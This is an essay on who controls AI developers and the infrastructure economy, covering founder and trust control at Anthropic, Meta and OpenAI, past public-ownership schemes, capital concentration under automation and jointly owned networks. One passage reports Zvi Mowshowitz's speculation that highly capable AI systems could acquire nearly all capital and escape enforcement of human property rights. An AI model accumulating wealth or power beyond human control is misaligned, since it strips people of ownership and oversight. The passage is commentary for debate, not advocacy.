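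Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the first draft of the filing had no founders' share. The trust already elected most of the directors, so investors could not have taken over the board through an ordinary election. The founders' share, added later, gave the founders power over the remaining seats and general shareholder votes, which the trust had not provided.

Critics of founder control think that insulating founders from investors can just as easily protect bad decisions. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, also objects that shareholders are losing their other ways to hold insiders to account. She notes that Texas now lets companies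 bar lawsuits from shareholders who don't own a very large stake, and that Delaware has made it easier for insiders to approve deals they have a personal interest in.

Anthropic's structure makes sense if the main danger is impatient investors, but it gives the public very little protection against a small group that nobody can remove. The founders choose some of the directors, and a group of trustees, who choose one another, selects the rest. A court could enforce the company's legal duties, but public shareholders can't replace the people in charge.

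### Meta and OpenAI

Mark Zuckerberg alone has that power at Meta. He has more than 60% of the votes, according to Renta, although he owned only about 13% of the shares in 2025. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders one new, non-voting Class C share for each share they held. If Zuckerberg then sold all his new shares, his claim on Meta's profits would fall from about 13% to 6.5%, but his share of the votes would stay the same.

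Union pension funds and other shareholders sued to stop the plan, as Rutz (2026) reported in *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. On 23 November, Meta agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial that begins on 19 April 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that this also delays a $60 billion share sale to help pay for AI. A Delaware court has already blocked a restructuring designed to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet company, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. Legal 500 expects Meta to do better because its charter already gives Zuckerberg the votes, whereas Cloudflare's founders tried to add to their control seven years after their company went public. If the pension funds win, they will prevent Zuckerberg from prolonging his control but will not gain any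 control themselves.

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has formal control of OpenAI. Under the structure adopted in October 2025, the foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. It received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, which can't appoint a majority of the board whatever its stake. At the time, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors, so largely the same people supervised and ran the business. Neither customers nor the public elect these directors.

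An earlier version of that structure failed its only serious test in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. No shareholder had the right to overrule the board, but more than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held valuable stakes in the company, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. The board had the votes it needed, but without the company's employees and computing it would have had little left to control. If AI came to do most of a developer's research, a similar threat to leave would carry less weight.

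| Company | Who has the deciding votes | Their claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders for general votes, and a trust for most board seats | About a tenth for the founders, before their gifts, and none for the trust |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% in 2025 |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | About 26% in October 2025 |

A national fund that bought 20% of the ordinary shares of Anthropic or Meta would therefore be in the same position as the investor facing a founder with 51%. It would receive a sizable share of any profit the company paid out, but the founders could ignore its votes.

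### Who votes other people's shares

Most companies have no founder with a majority, so large investors can have more influence. In *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston tried to trace who controls the world's big companies. They started with 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database and followed their shareholders, the shareholders' shareholders and so on, through about a million ownership links. They then credited each shareholder with control over the revenue of the companies it held shares in, directly or through other companies.

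Just 737 shareholders controlled 80% of the value of all these companies. A core group of 147 companies, which largely owned one another, controlled almost 40%. About three-quarters of the 147 were financial firms such as Barclays and AXA.

The study shows how unequal shareholdings are when indirect stakes are included, but it doesn't show that 147 companies run the world economy. Critics pointed out that many of these firms hold shares for their clients and seldom try to direct the companies they invest in. The calculation measures potential control, and the 147 companies could use theirs as a group only if they agreed. The data also predate the 2008 financial crisis, which destroyed Lehman Brothers, one of the companies in the core.

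Since then the argument has moved to index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list instead of choosing among them. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast an average of about 25% of the votes at America's 500 largest listed companies, and projected that this could rise to about 40% within two decades. If the three voted as one block and the other votes were spread among many small holders, a quarter of the votes cast would make them decisive a third of the time. In *The Problem of Twelve* (2018), the law professor John Coates warned that about a dozen people could gain practical power over most large American public companies.

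Bebchuk and Hirst worry more that the managers will use this power too little. Suppose an index fund has a $1 billion stake in a company, and its manager could raise the company's value by 1% by pressing for better directors. The fund's investors would gain $10 million. With a fee of 0.05%, the manager would earn another $5,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for the staff to do the work. The manager also wants companies to choose it to run their pension plans, so it has a reason not to annoy their executives.

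Index funds can still influence a company when another investor leads the campaign. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned only about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three of the company's 12 board seats. The big three index managers all supported some of its candidates. The savers whose money was in the index funds had almost no part in that decision.

BlackRock and some of its rivals now let certain clients choose how to vote their portion of a fund. This gives savers some control over votes that the manager would otherwise cast as one influential block, but each saver's portion has little influence on its own. Most people with a pension also don't want to study hundreds of company ballots a year.

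### How small owners could get real power

Defenders of distributed ownership can accept nearly all of this and reply that shareholders' control depends on how the ownership is designed. Suppose citizens own 20% of an AI company with no controlling founder. If they held the shares in personal accounts, their votes would be scattered like other shareholders' votes. A public fund could vote the whole 20% as one block, which would decide the outcome half the time if half the other holders' shares were voted.

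Someone still has to decide how the fund votes. Citizens could decide by ballot, with the fund casting all its votes for the winning side, much as four of Anthropic's founders can direct the votes of all seven. If a third of citizens took part, about 17% of all citizens could decide how the fund voted everyone's shares. That may be acceptable, since elections often work similarly, but it would reward whoever could mobilise a determined minority. If the fund's managers decided instead, citizens would depend on them as savers depend on BlackRock.

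A well-run block of shares can still be outvoted. Norway's sovereign wealth fund publishes its votes before company meetings so that other investors can see them. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion. It held just over 1% of the shares, and the package passed with more than three-quarters of the votes cast.

A veto needs fewer votes than control does. At Volkswagen, major decisions require more than four-fifths of the votes, so Lower Saxony, which has a fifth, can block them. If a decision needs a share *q* of the votes, anyone with more than 1 − *q* can stop it. A public fund with 10% of a company would have a veto over any decision that needed 91% support. But so would any other investor with 10%, and the company might struggle to decide anything.

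The law can attach a veto to a share. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that carries no claim on profits but lets it veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials objected. By contrast, the government's 9.9% stake in Intel, worth billions of dollars, gave it almost no formal control. The golden share is closer to what someone worried about domination would want, provided that the public has some say over how the government uses it.

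Reserved board seats don't give control unless they make up a majority. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the supervisory board, but the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied smaller companies, using a 1994 reform that stopped requiring new ones to give workers a third of the seats. They found that the seats had little or no effect on wages, though companies with worker directors invested more. Directors in a minority can't stop a company's plans, but they can learn about them and argue against them, which may be worth having.

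Even a majority of the board does not directly make most decisions about who can use the infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how this works at Anthropic, where the trust and the founders elect directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives and their staff decide how Claude works, what it costs and what it refuses to do. A decision that drops a merchant to the tenth page of search results may never reach a board meeting. A public veto would protect merchants better if the company's charter applied it to specific acts, such as raising tolls or cutting off a whole group of users, and gave them a way to complain when the company broke the rule. The charter would also have to prevent the other shareholders from abolishing the veto without the public's consent.

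## Whether broad ownership lasts

Even if a government gave every citizen an equal stake in the AI economy, with a veto attached, a few hundred people could own most of it twenty years later. Citizens might sell their shares, company insiders might dilute them by issuing new shares to themselves, or a later government might take back what an earlier one gave. Even without any of this, the citizens' shares might grow in value more slowly than other people's wealth. Sale, dilution and political reversal are all well documented. Slow growth mainly worries people who expect machines to do most of the work, and it may be the hardest of these problems to fix.

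### Russia's vouchers

Russia's mass privatisation began in October 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin announced that every Russian, including children, would receive a voucher. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, then about $32 (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Holders could sell their vouchers, put them into an investment fund or use them to bid for shares in state companies. By February 1994, the programme had created 40 million new shareholders. By the end of June, when the vouchers expired, between 12,000 and 14,000 medium-sized and large companies had passed into private ownership, according to the World Bank. They employed more than 14 million people, about half of Russia's industrial workforce.

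Much of the ownership never reached the wider public. Managers and workers could get shares in their own company before anyone else, cheaply or for nothing, because the reformers feared they would otherwise block the programme. Everyone else had to bid in later auctions, at much higher prices. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds*, about 500 funds collected 23.2% of all the vouchers but ended up with 5.7% of the ownership.

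Many Russians sold their privatization vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* reported a poll, taken near the end of the programme, in which 30% had sold their vouchers for cash, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them, so more than half had no stake. Some of the others had invested in unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the money. Selling was often sensible, since prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992 and a family could spend the cash on food.

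People who kept their shares could still lose wealth and voting power through dilution. Suppose a company is worth $1 million and has 1,000 shares, of which a retired welder owns ten, worth $10,000. The managers issue another 1,000 shares and sell them to themselves for $100 each. The company is now worth $1.1 million, or $550 a share, so the welder's ten shares have lost 45% of their value and half their voting power.

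Shareholders in a country with strong courts can usually stop insiders from enriching themselves at the company's expense. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they concluded that it tends to produce "massive self-dealing" where a country lacks the means to control it. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, surveyed 148 voucher funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and found that even these professional investors had little influence, because insiders dominated the companies.

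### Loans for shares

Many people blame a later deal for the rise of Russia's oligarchs. In 1995 the government, short of cash, borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen and companies, with shares in 12 large state companies as security. If it didn't repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. It didn't repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves.

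*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes the first auction, held in the Siberian town of Surgut for the right to lend against a 40% stake in an oil company. The local airport closed that day, a paperwork problem kept a third bidder out, and the company's own pension fund won.

The state had owned the shares, so the deal cost the public as a whole, not voucher holders in particular. Treisman agrees that it looked corrupt but thinks people exaggerate its importance. The shares made up 8% to 10% of a very small stock market. At the five companies that account for most of his estimate, the buyers paid about $727 million less than the market price, or roughly $5 per Russian. The biggest discounts went to Soviet-era managers, who got 89% off at the oil company LUKoil, while the banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky got 45% off at its competitor Yukos. State companies in other countries commonly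 sold their shares at about a third off.

Khodorkovsky's group paid about $160 million for 45% of Yukos. Guriev and Rachinsky (2006), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, put his wealth at $24.4 billion. Treisman defends the sales by arguing that buyers took a real risk, because the Communists looked likely to win the 1996 election and cancel them. He calculates that $150 million invested in Russian shares generally in November 1995 would have grown to $5.2 billion by May 2008. This is a reasonable defence of the price but not of the auctions, because rivals who couldn't bid had no chance to take the same risk. In any case, insiders already controlled most of the privatised companies, so broad ownership had largely failed before these auctions began.

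A later World Bank evaluation concluded that Estonia's approach was better. Estonia let citizens use vouchers only for minority stakes in companies where a main investor had already bought control. The citizens' shares were then more likely to keep their value, but the citizens had no prospect of running the companies.

### Shares that nobody could sell

In Alaska, by contrast, the US Congress banned share sales for 20 years. A 1971 act gave Alaska Natives 44 million acres and $962.5 million to settle their land claims. Most of this went to 12 regional corporations and about 200 village corporations, owned by some 80,000 Alaska Natives, who typically received 100 shares in each of their two corporations. During the ban, they could still leave the shares to relatives.

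Congress had reason to be cautious. After an 1887 law divided many reservations into private plots, Native Americans' land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, partly because owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes.

As the end of the 20 years approached, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and get the land with them. Congress changed the law in 1988 so that the ban would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. None of the regional corporations is known to have done so, and more than fifty years after the settlement they still belong mainly to the original shareholders and their families.

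The ban kept ownership broad but didn't make the shares valuable. The economist Steve Colt estimated in *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"* (2001) that by 1993 the regional corporations had lost about $380 million, nearly four-fifths of their original cash, in businesses they ran themselves. The settlement did better at evening out luck between the corporations. Each regional corporation has to share 70% of its revenue from minerals and timber on its land among all 12, so one that happened to receive an oilfield doesn't leave the others far behind.

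Children born after the act passed received no shares. They could get them only by gift or inheritance, unless the shareholders voted to issue new shares to them, which would dilute everyone else's. Several corporations have issued such shares, including Arctic Slope, one of the richest. A single grant of AI shares would create the same problem within a generation.

### Alaska's dividend

All Alaskans have an interest in another pool of wealth, the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund and barred the government from spending the principal. The fund's earnings have paid for a yearly dividend to nearly every resident since 1982. Voters were very attached to it. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed using some of the earnings to help balance the state budget.

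By 2016 the price of oil had collapsed, and Alaska had a deficit of about $3 billion and no state income or sales tax. Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for that year's dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. It ruled that the constitution protected the principal, but that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, and the governor could veto it.

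A loss of $1,000 was 5% of income for someone living on $20,000 a year, but half a percent for someone on $200,000. An income tax could have raised the same amount with much less harm to the poor, but richer residents would have paid more under it, so they had good reason to prefer the cut.

Since 2018, a yearly withdrawal of about 5% of the Alaska Permanent Fund has paid for both dividends and public services, so a larger dividend leaves less money for services such as schools. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. In the decade to 2025, the dividend shrank while the fund grew from about $53 billion to more than $80 billion.

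### Norway's spending rule

Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, and spends some of the fund's value each year through the ordinary budget instead of paying citizens a dividend. Under a rule adopted in 2001, governments should spend no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. For a fund of $2 trillion, 3% is $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

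The rule is a political agreement that parliament could abandon, but governments of both left and right have largely kept to it. They spent more than 3% during the pandemic in 2020, as the rule allows in a downturn, and were back below 3% by 2022. Norway's high taxes on income and sales make the rule easier to keep, because when the oil price falls, the government has more other revenue than Alaska's had.

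Norway's spending rule protects the size of its fund, but not the fund's share of the world's wealth. If the fund earns 3% after inflation and the government spends 3%, the fund stays the same size while other investors' wealth grows. The fund has in fact grown, because the state kept adding oil money and stocks did better than expected.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

In the mid-1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist for Sweden's main trade union federation, proposed that larger companies issue new shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to funds that the unions would control. If a company made an annual profit of 10% of its value, the other owners' share would shrink by about 2% a year. The funds would own half the company after about 35 years.

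Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, after tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm. Five regional funds bought shares with money from a tax on profits and a payroll levy, and no fund could hold 8% or more of the votes in a listed company. They bought only a few per cent of the Swedish stock market. When a centre-right government took office in 1991, it abolished the funds and put much of their roughly 22 billion kronor into research foundations.

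The funds had no constitutional protection and had always divided the parties. They also paid nothing to individuals, so abolishing them didn't reduce anyone's income. In Alaska, by contrast, a politician who proposed ending the dividend would have to justify the loss to nearly every household. The dividend has shrunk a great deal, but the state still pays it.

### When capital no longer needs workers

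All these schemes operated in economies where most people earned wages. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider what would happen to wealth if machines could do all the work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless governments redistribute it or a disaster such as a war intervenes. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

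Suppose a bakery has one baker and one oven. A second oven helps a little, and a tenth is useless unless the owner hires more bakers. As owners buy more ovens, each oven earns less and bakers' wages rise, so accumulating wealth lowers the return on it.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which firms increase machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. Accumulating capital increases the share of income that goes to capital if the elasticity is above 1, and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, at least in the United States, capital has not been highly substitutable for labour.

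If each new oven came with a robot baker, and robots also built the robots, the tenth oven could earn as much as the first. Capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise towards 100% after full automation.

Income would then become at least as unequal as the ownership of productive assets. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. It is probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, because the richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares that households hold and the poorest half own 1%. Many poorer families' main asset is a house, which would earn little in an economy of robot factories.

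Inequality could keep growing from there, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. A large investor can pay for better advice and buy into promising companies before the public can. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of technology that outsiders can't easily assess. AI might help small investors pool their savings and judge such companies, so Trammell and Patel don't claim to know how far returns will diverge.

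### The replies

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson disputes the assumption that human work would lose its value. He points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did 200 years later, yet people found new jobs that nobody had imagined. He expects people to keep wanting art, company and entertainment from each other.

There is some experimental support for this. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described a study in which people offered real money for an art print, and offered much more for a unique print by a person than for one by AI. When people were told that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human's print but about the same for the AI's. Trammell, speaking earlier in the same interview, was more doubtful. He said a medieval Mongolian might have predicted that automation would leave people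 spending all their money on singers. Instead, people found new machine-made things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

Thompson also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted. This is a good answer to concerns about envy, but it doesn't address domination, because a family could live in luxury and still be unable to refuse the demands of the people who controlled its supplies.

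Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes that capital could accumulate without limit. People invest only if they expect to cover depreciation, the yearly loss in an asset's value, and earn something extra for waiting. Fast progress in AI makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return investors need. If a chip loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% on top, it has to earn at least 33% a year. Capital's share of income could reach 100% while workers' labor still had value only if capital kept earning the required return however much of it people had already built. Albrecht thinks the share might instead settle at 70% or 80%.

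This is a strong objection to the claim that wages will become negligible, but a weaker one to the claim that ownership will concentrate. Even if wages survive, one group's wealth can outgrow another's whenever that group saves or earns more. Wages would still at least let ordinary people keep buying shares.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but doubts the premises. He asks why humans would still own most of the capital, or why anyone would enforce their property rights, once AI systems were more capable than people at everything. He expects that AI systems, if they could own property, would invest it better than people and end up with nearly all of it. Thompson has a similar doubt about property law. If they are right, owning shares wouldn't protect people for long, whether the shares were divided equally or left with the rich.

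### How quickly a public fund falls behind

A public fund could lose its place even at fairly ordinary rates of return. Suppose private owners and a public fund each start with $1 trillion. The private owners earn 10% a year and reinvest 90% of it, so their wealth grows by 9%. The fund earns 7%, because it can't buy into the best private companies, and pays half of it to citizens, so it grows by 3.5%. With continuous compounding, the fund's share of the total after *t* years is

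e^(0.035*t*) / (e^(0.035*t*) + e^(0.09*t*)).

After 30 years, the private owners have about $14.9 trillion and the fund has about $2.9 trillion, so the public share has fallen from 50% to about 16%. If the fund had paid citizens nothing over those 30 years, it would have about $8.2 trillion, but its share would still be only about 35%.

In this example, the fund's annual payments to citizens rise from $35 billion in the first year to about $100 billion by the end, so citizens have not become poorer. Their smaller share matters more when they compete with the private owners for something scarce, such as land, votes at company meetings or politicians' attention.

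The 10% and 7% are invented, and a gap that large might not last for 30 years. The table below changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | Public share after 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The fund also earns 10%, but still pays out half | 23% |
| The fund earns 7% and pays out nothing | 35% |
| Private owners also have to spend half their returns | 39% |
| The fund earns 10% and reinvests 90% of it | 50% |
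| 2.75% of private wealth passes to the fund each year | 50% |

### Ways to close the gap

Equal access to private investments would do more for citizens' income than for their share of the wealth. If the fund earned 10% and still paid out half, it would pay citizens about $224 billion a year by the end instead of $100 billion, but its share of the total would still fall to 23%. Trammell and Patel suggest helping small investors pool their money, letting banks invest deposits more freely, and taxing private companies more than public ones so that more of them list their shares. Norway's government, however, rejected its central bank's advice in 2024 to let the oil fund buy shares in unlisted companies more generally, partly because such investments are expensive and hard to scrutinise.

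Taxing capital could keep the public share at half. In the example, the government would transfer 2.75% of private wealth to the fund each year, which is 27.5% of what the private owners earn. The fund and private wealth would then both grow by 6.25% a year. This assumes the owners don't respond to the tax by saving less or moving their investments abroad, but they probably would.

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying a tax like this. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. With a 20% tax on their returns, companies would have to offer 6.25% before tax to attract them. Projects that earn less than that wouldn't go ahead, so workers would have less equipment and earn lower wages. International agreement wouldn't solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

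His objection is serious while most people live on wages. If the tax reduced a $50,000 wage by 4%, the worker would lose $2,000, which might be more than she received from the public fund. If machines had already reduced her wage to $5,000, the same 4% cut would cost her only $200. A capital tax therefore suits the economy that Trammell and Patel describe better than it suits today's.

They accept that the tax would slow growth and also worry about capital flight. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If he puts all his new investment in the other country and earns 5% a year, his holdings there double in about a decade. If he earns 100% a year, as might be possible in an economy of self-replicating robots, they double in one year. Governments would then have much less time to agree on a common tax.

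The tax that supplies a fund doesn't have to fall on capital. Trammell told Patel that a government could use a broad tax, such as one on consumption, to buy shares for everyone. A flat consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend. But Trammell and Patel warn that a flat tax with equal payments to everyone would only slow the concentration of capital. Stopping it would require a system that takes proportionally more from the richest.

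Repeated grants could give the public new assets directly. Frequent grants would be easier on everyone because each could be smaller. In the example, a government that waited 15 years would have to transfer 28% of private wealth at once to bring the public share back to half, and that share would fall to about 30% again by year 30. Frequent grants would also include people born after the first one. Trammell and Patel suggest a grant to every baby, alongside heavier taxes on large inheritances. People seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves, so they argue that an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving. Mowshowitz replies that very rich people in such a future may not die, in which case they would leave no inheritance to tax.

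New grants would also help with the choice of assets, a problem Imas raised in the interview with Patel. If a government gave everyone shares in today's leading AI developer, a robotics company founded later might take all of that developer's business. With yearly grants, the government could buy shares in the robotics company too.

Trammell and Patel would also consider forcing rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American law already requires of charitable foundations. In the example, making private owners spend half their returns leaves the public with 39%. Mowshowitz thinks this would cause enormous waste and that officials would struggle to define spending. It would be hard to catch an owner who invested in a second robot factory but reported it as spending on a hobby.

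### Which designs survived

| Scheme | What lasted | What gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's vouchers | Private ownership of companies | Broad ownership, within a few years |
| Alaska Native corporations | Ownership by the original families | Much of the early cash, and equal treatment of later generations |
| Alaska's dividend | The fund's principal | The formula for the dividend |
| Norway's fund | The fund and its spending rule | Nothing important so far |
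| Sweden's wage-earner funds | Research foundations that received some of the money | The funds |

Bans on selling and legal protection for the principal have the best records. Promises about yearly payments did worse, because a government short of money could break them without touching the fund. Tradable shares did worst, though Russia in 1992 also had weak courts and very high inflation, which would have made any design harder to sustain. Norway's experience suggests that broad political support can substitute for a constitutional guarantee, at least in a rich country that also collects plenty of tax.

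A scheme for AI shares could ban selling, protect the fund's principal, and give shareholders a legal right to a fixed percentage of the fund each year. This would protect broad ownership fairly well against sale and political reversal. It would also need strong company law, because insiders can easily dilute the stakes of shareholders who can't sell.

None of those protections would stop the public share from shrinking if private wealth grew faster. The funds in Alaska and Norway avoided much of this problem because they received new oil money almost every year. A public fund that started with one large grant of AI shares would have no such regular additions unless the government also gave it part of the revenue from a tax or required companies to keep issuing it new shares.

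## Whether infrastructure owned by its users or the public stays open

Most of the schemes described so far would give people part of a company. Another approach is to give the infrastructure itself to the businesses that depend on it, or to a public body, so that whoever sets the terms is also subject to them. Railways, newspapers and banks have owned infrastructure jointly. They mostly treated their fellow owners fairly, but shut out competitors until a court stopped them. Public payment systems in Brazil and India have admitted almost everyone, although two private apps now handle most of India's payments.

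### The bridges at St. Louis

In the early 1900s, 24 railways ended at St. Louis and none ran through it, because few could afford their own bridge over the Mississippi. Fourteen of them owned the Terminal Railroad Association, which controlled every practical way across.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) recounts that railways at St. Louis once had a choice of two bridges and a ferry company that carried their wagons by boat. Congress tried to keep the bridges in competition by barring shareholders in any other bridge from owning shares in the newer one. It later dropped the condition, and the association soon took control of both bridges. When the Rock Island railway tried to buy the ferry company, the association bid against it, and the share price rose sharply. They settled by making the Rock Island one of the association's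 owners.

Both bridges stayed open to any railway at the same toll, but trains could reach them only over the association's tracks. Outsiders paid the same charges as owners, and the association paid no dividends. But nothing guaranteed outsiders this treatment, and any one owner could block another railway from becoming an owner. A new bridge would have struggled to find customers, because the owners controlled about a third of America's railway mileage and had promised to send all their cross-river traffic through the association forever.

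Local manufacturers had no vote. The association added a charge to most freight that originated within about 100 miles and crossed the river, but not to freight from East St. Louis, on the Illinois side. A St. Louis factory that sold goods to the east therefore paid more for shipping than a competitor across the river.

The government asked the Supreme Court to break up the association. The justices preferred to keep the single system, which saved the railways from building duplicate bridges and yards. They ordered the owners to admit any railway as an equal owner, or to let it use the tracks on equal terms if it didn't want to be an owner. In 1924 the Court held that this order did not regulate rates. The order gave railways access to the system, but a railway that thought the charges were too high had to complain to the Interstate Commerce Commission.

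### Why newspapers kept their competitors out

The Associated Press (AP) was a non-profit co-operative of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news. Its members promised not to sell news to non-members. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), this promise bound 1,179 of America's 1,803 English-language dailies, which had 83% of the circulation.

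A newspaper could join the Associated Press (AP) without paying if it wouldn't compete with any member. Otherwise, it needed the consent of its local competitor or a majority vote of the members. If it relied on the vote, it also had to pay a tenth of everything AP had collected from members in the same local market since 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, the fee was $1,432,142.73.

Suppose a news service costs $1 million a year and 1,000 member newspapers split the bill equally. Admitting another newspaper would save each member about $1 a year. But if the newcomer would take $50,000 of advertising from one member, that member has a strong reason to keep it out. The other 999 would save money by admitting it, but they may still vote for a strict admission rule because each wants protection from new competitors in its own town.

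AP's members weren't equal either. They got an extra vote for every $25 of AP bonds they held, and 99 of the 1,247 members held more than half of the bonds. The trial court found that the bondholders' votes decided who became a director.

Illinois's supreme court had ruled against an earlier version of these restrictions in 1900. AP responded by reorganising in New York, where a member could no longer veto a competitor outright but could lodge a protest that only four-fifths of the members could overrule. The federal courts did not stop AP from discriminating against its members' competitors until 1945.

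The newspapers argued in their defense that other agencies also sold news and that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. The justices rejected both arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes the case as a contest between the rights of dominant newspapers and those of readers and smaller papers. AI developers could make a similar free-speech argument against having to share a system, but this ruling would be a strong precedent against them.

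### Visa under its member banks

Banks owned Visa from 1970 to 2008. Any number could join, and about 14,000 American banks and other lenders had done so by 2003 (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, *Second Circuit Decision in U.S. v. Visa*). Visa operated as a non-profit, while its members earned fees from shops' sales. On a $100 sale, the shop typically received $98, the bank that issued the customer's card kept $1.40 and the shop's bank kept 60 cents.

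Visa and Mastercard were owned largely by the same banks. In 1991 Visa adopted a by-law that ended the membership of any American bank that issued American Express or Discover cards, and Mastercard adopted a similar rule in 1996. Each network still let banks issue the other's cards. American Express tried to persuade banks in the continental United States to issue its cards, but none would give up Visa and Mastercard, which together had 73% of spending on credit and charge cards in 1999. Abroad, where Visa's by-law didn't apply, banks did issue American Express cards, and Visa responded by improving what it offered them.

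Visa and Mastercard compared their rules to an exclusive contract between Coca-Cola and its hauliers. The judges rejected the comparison because Coca-Cola is one company, while thousands of competing banks had agreed on the card rules among themselves. They upheld an order ending both rules.

In March 2008 Visa sold shares to the public for $17.9 billion, according to CNNMoney's *Visa IPO prices at record $17.9B* (2008). The trade publication Electronic Payments International reported that about 13,300 banks and financial companies owned Visa before the sale and expected to share $10.2 billion of the proceeds. Visa's charter prevents any one new owner from dominating the rest by barring stockholders from holding more than 15% of the shares, according to Visa's *Class B-1, B-2, B-3 and C Common Stockholders Information*.

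The sale ended the banks' joint control, but shops had no say before or after it. It also gave Visa's managers a reason to seek profit for the network itself. In its 2024 financial year, Visa made $19.7 billion of profit on $35.9 billion of revenue. The growth of card payments explains some of that profit, but a non-profit network with the same traffic could have charged much less.

### Swift and the governments above it

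Swift, the co-operative that carries payment messages between banks, still belongs to some of its users. About 2,400 institutions own it and more than 11,000 use it, according to Swift. The countries that use it most hold the most shares. Swift says the six countries with the most shares can propose two directors each, the next ten one each, and all the others up to three between them. So 16 countries can propose 22 of the 25 directors.

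These owners have also protected their own business. Finextra's *Swift shareholders in historic corporate access vote* reported that the owners agreed to let some listed companies exchange messages with banks, but not with one another. A car maker, for example, could use Swift to tell its bank to pay a supplier, but not to send the supplier an invoice.

Swift's owners have been unable to stop governments from cutting banks off. Swift (2012) announced that an EU decision forced it to disconnect Iranian banks, which its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". Many of them returned in 2016, after the EU lifted sanctions on them. EU law also made Swift disconnect designated Russian banks in 2022 and 2025. Russia's central bank belonged to a forum that discusses Swift's oversight, but membership gave it no power to stop the disconnections.

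In 2014 Swift said it would not respond to "individual calls and pressure" to disconnect anyone. In November 2018 it suspended some Iranian banks without an EU order. The United States had just restored its sanctions on Iran and had warned that it might penalise Swift, while the EU had told European companies not to comply with those sanctions. Swift called the suspension a regrettable step to protect the stability of the financial system. That explanation may be sincere, but the American threat probably played a part too.

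### Pix and UPI

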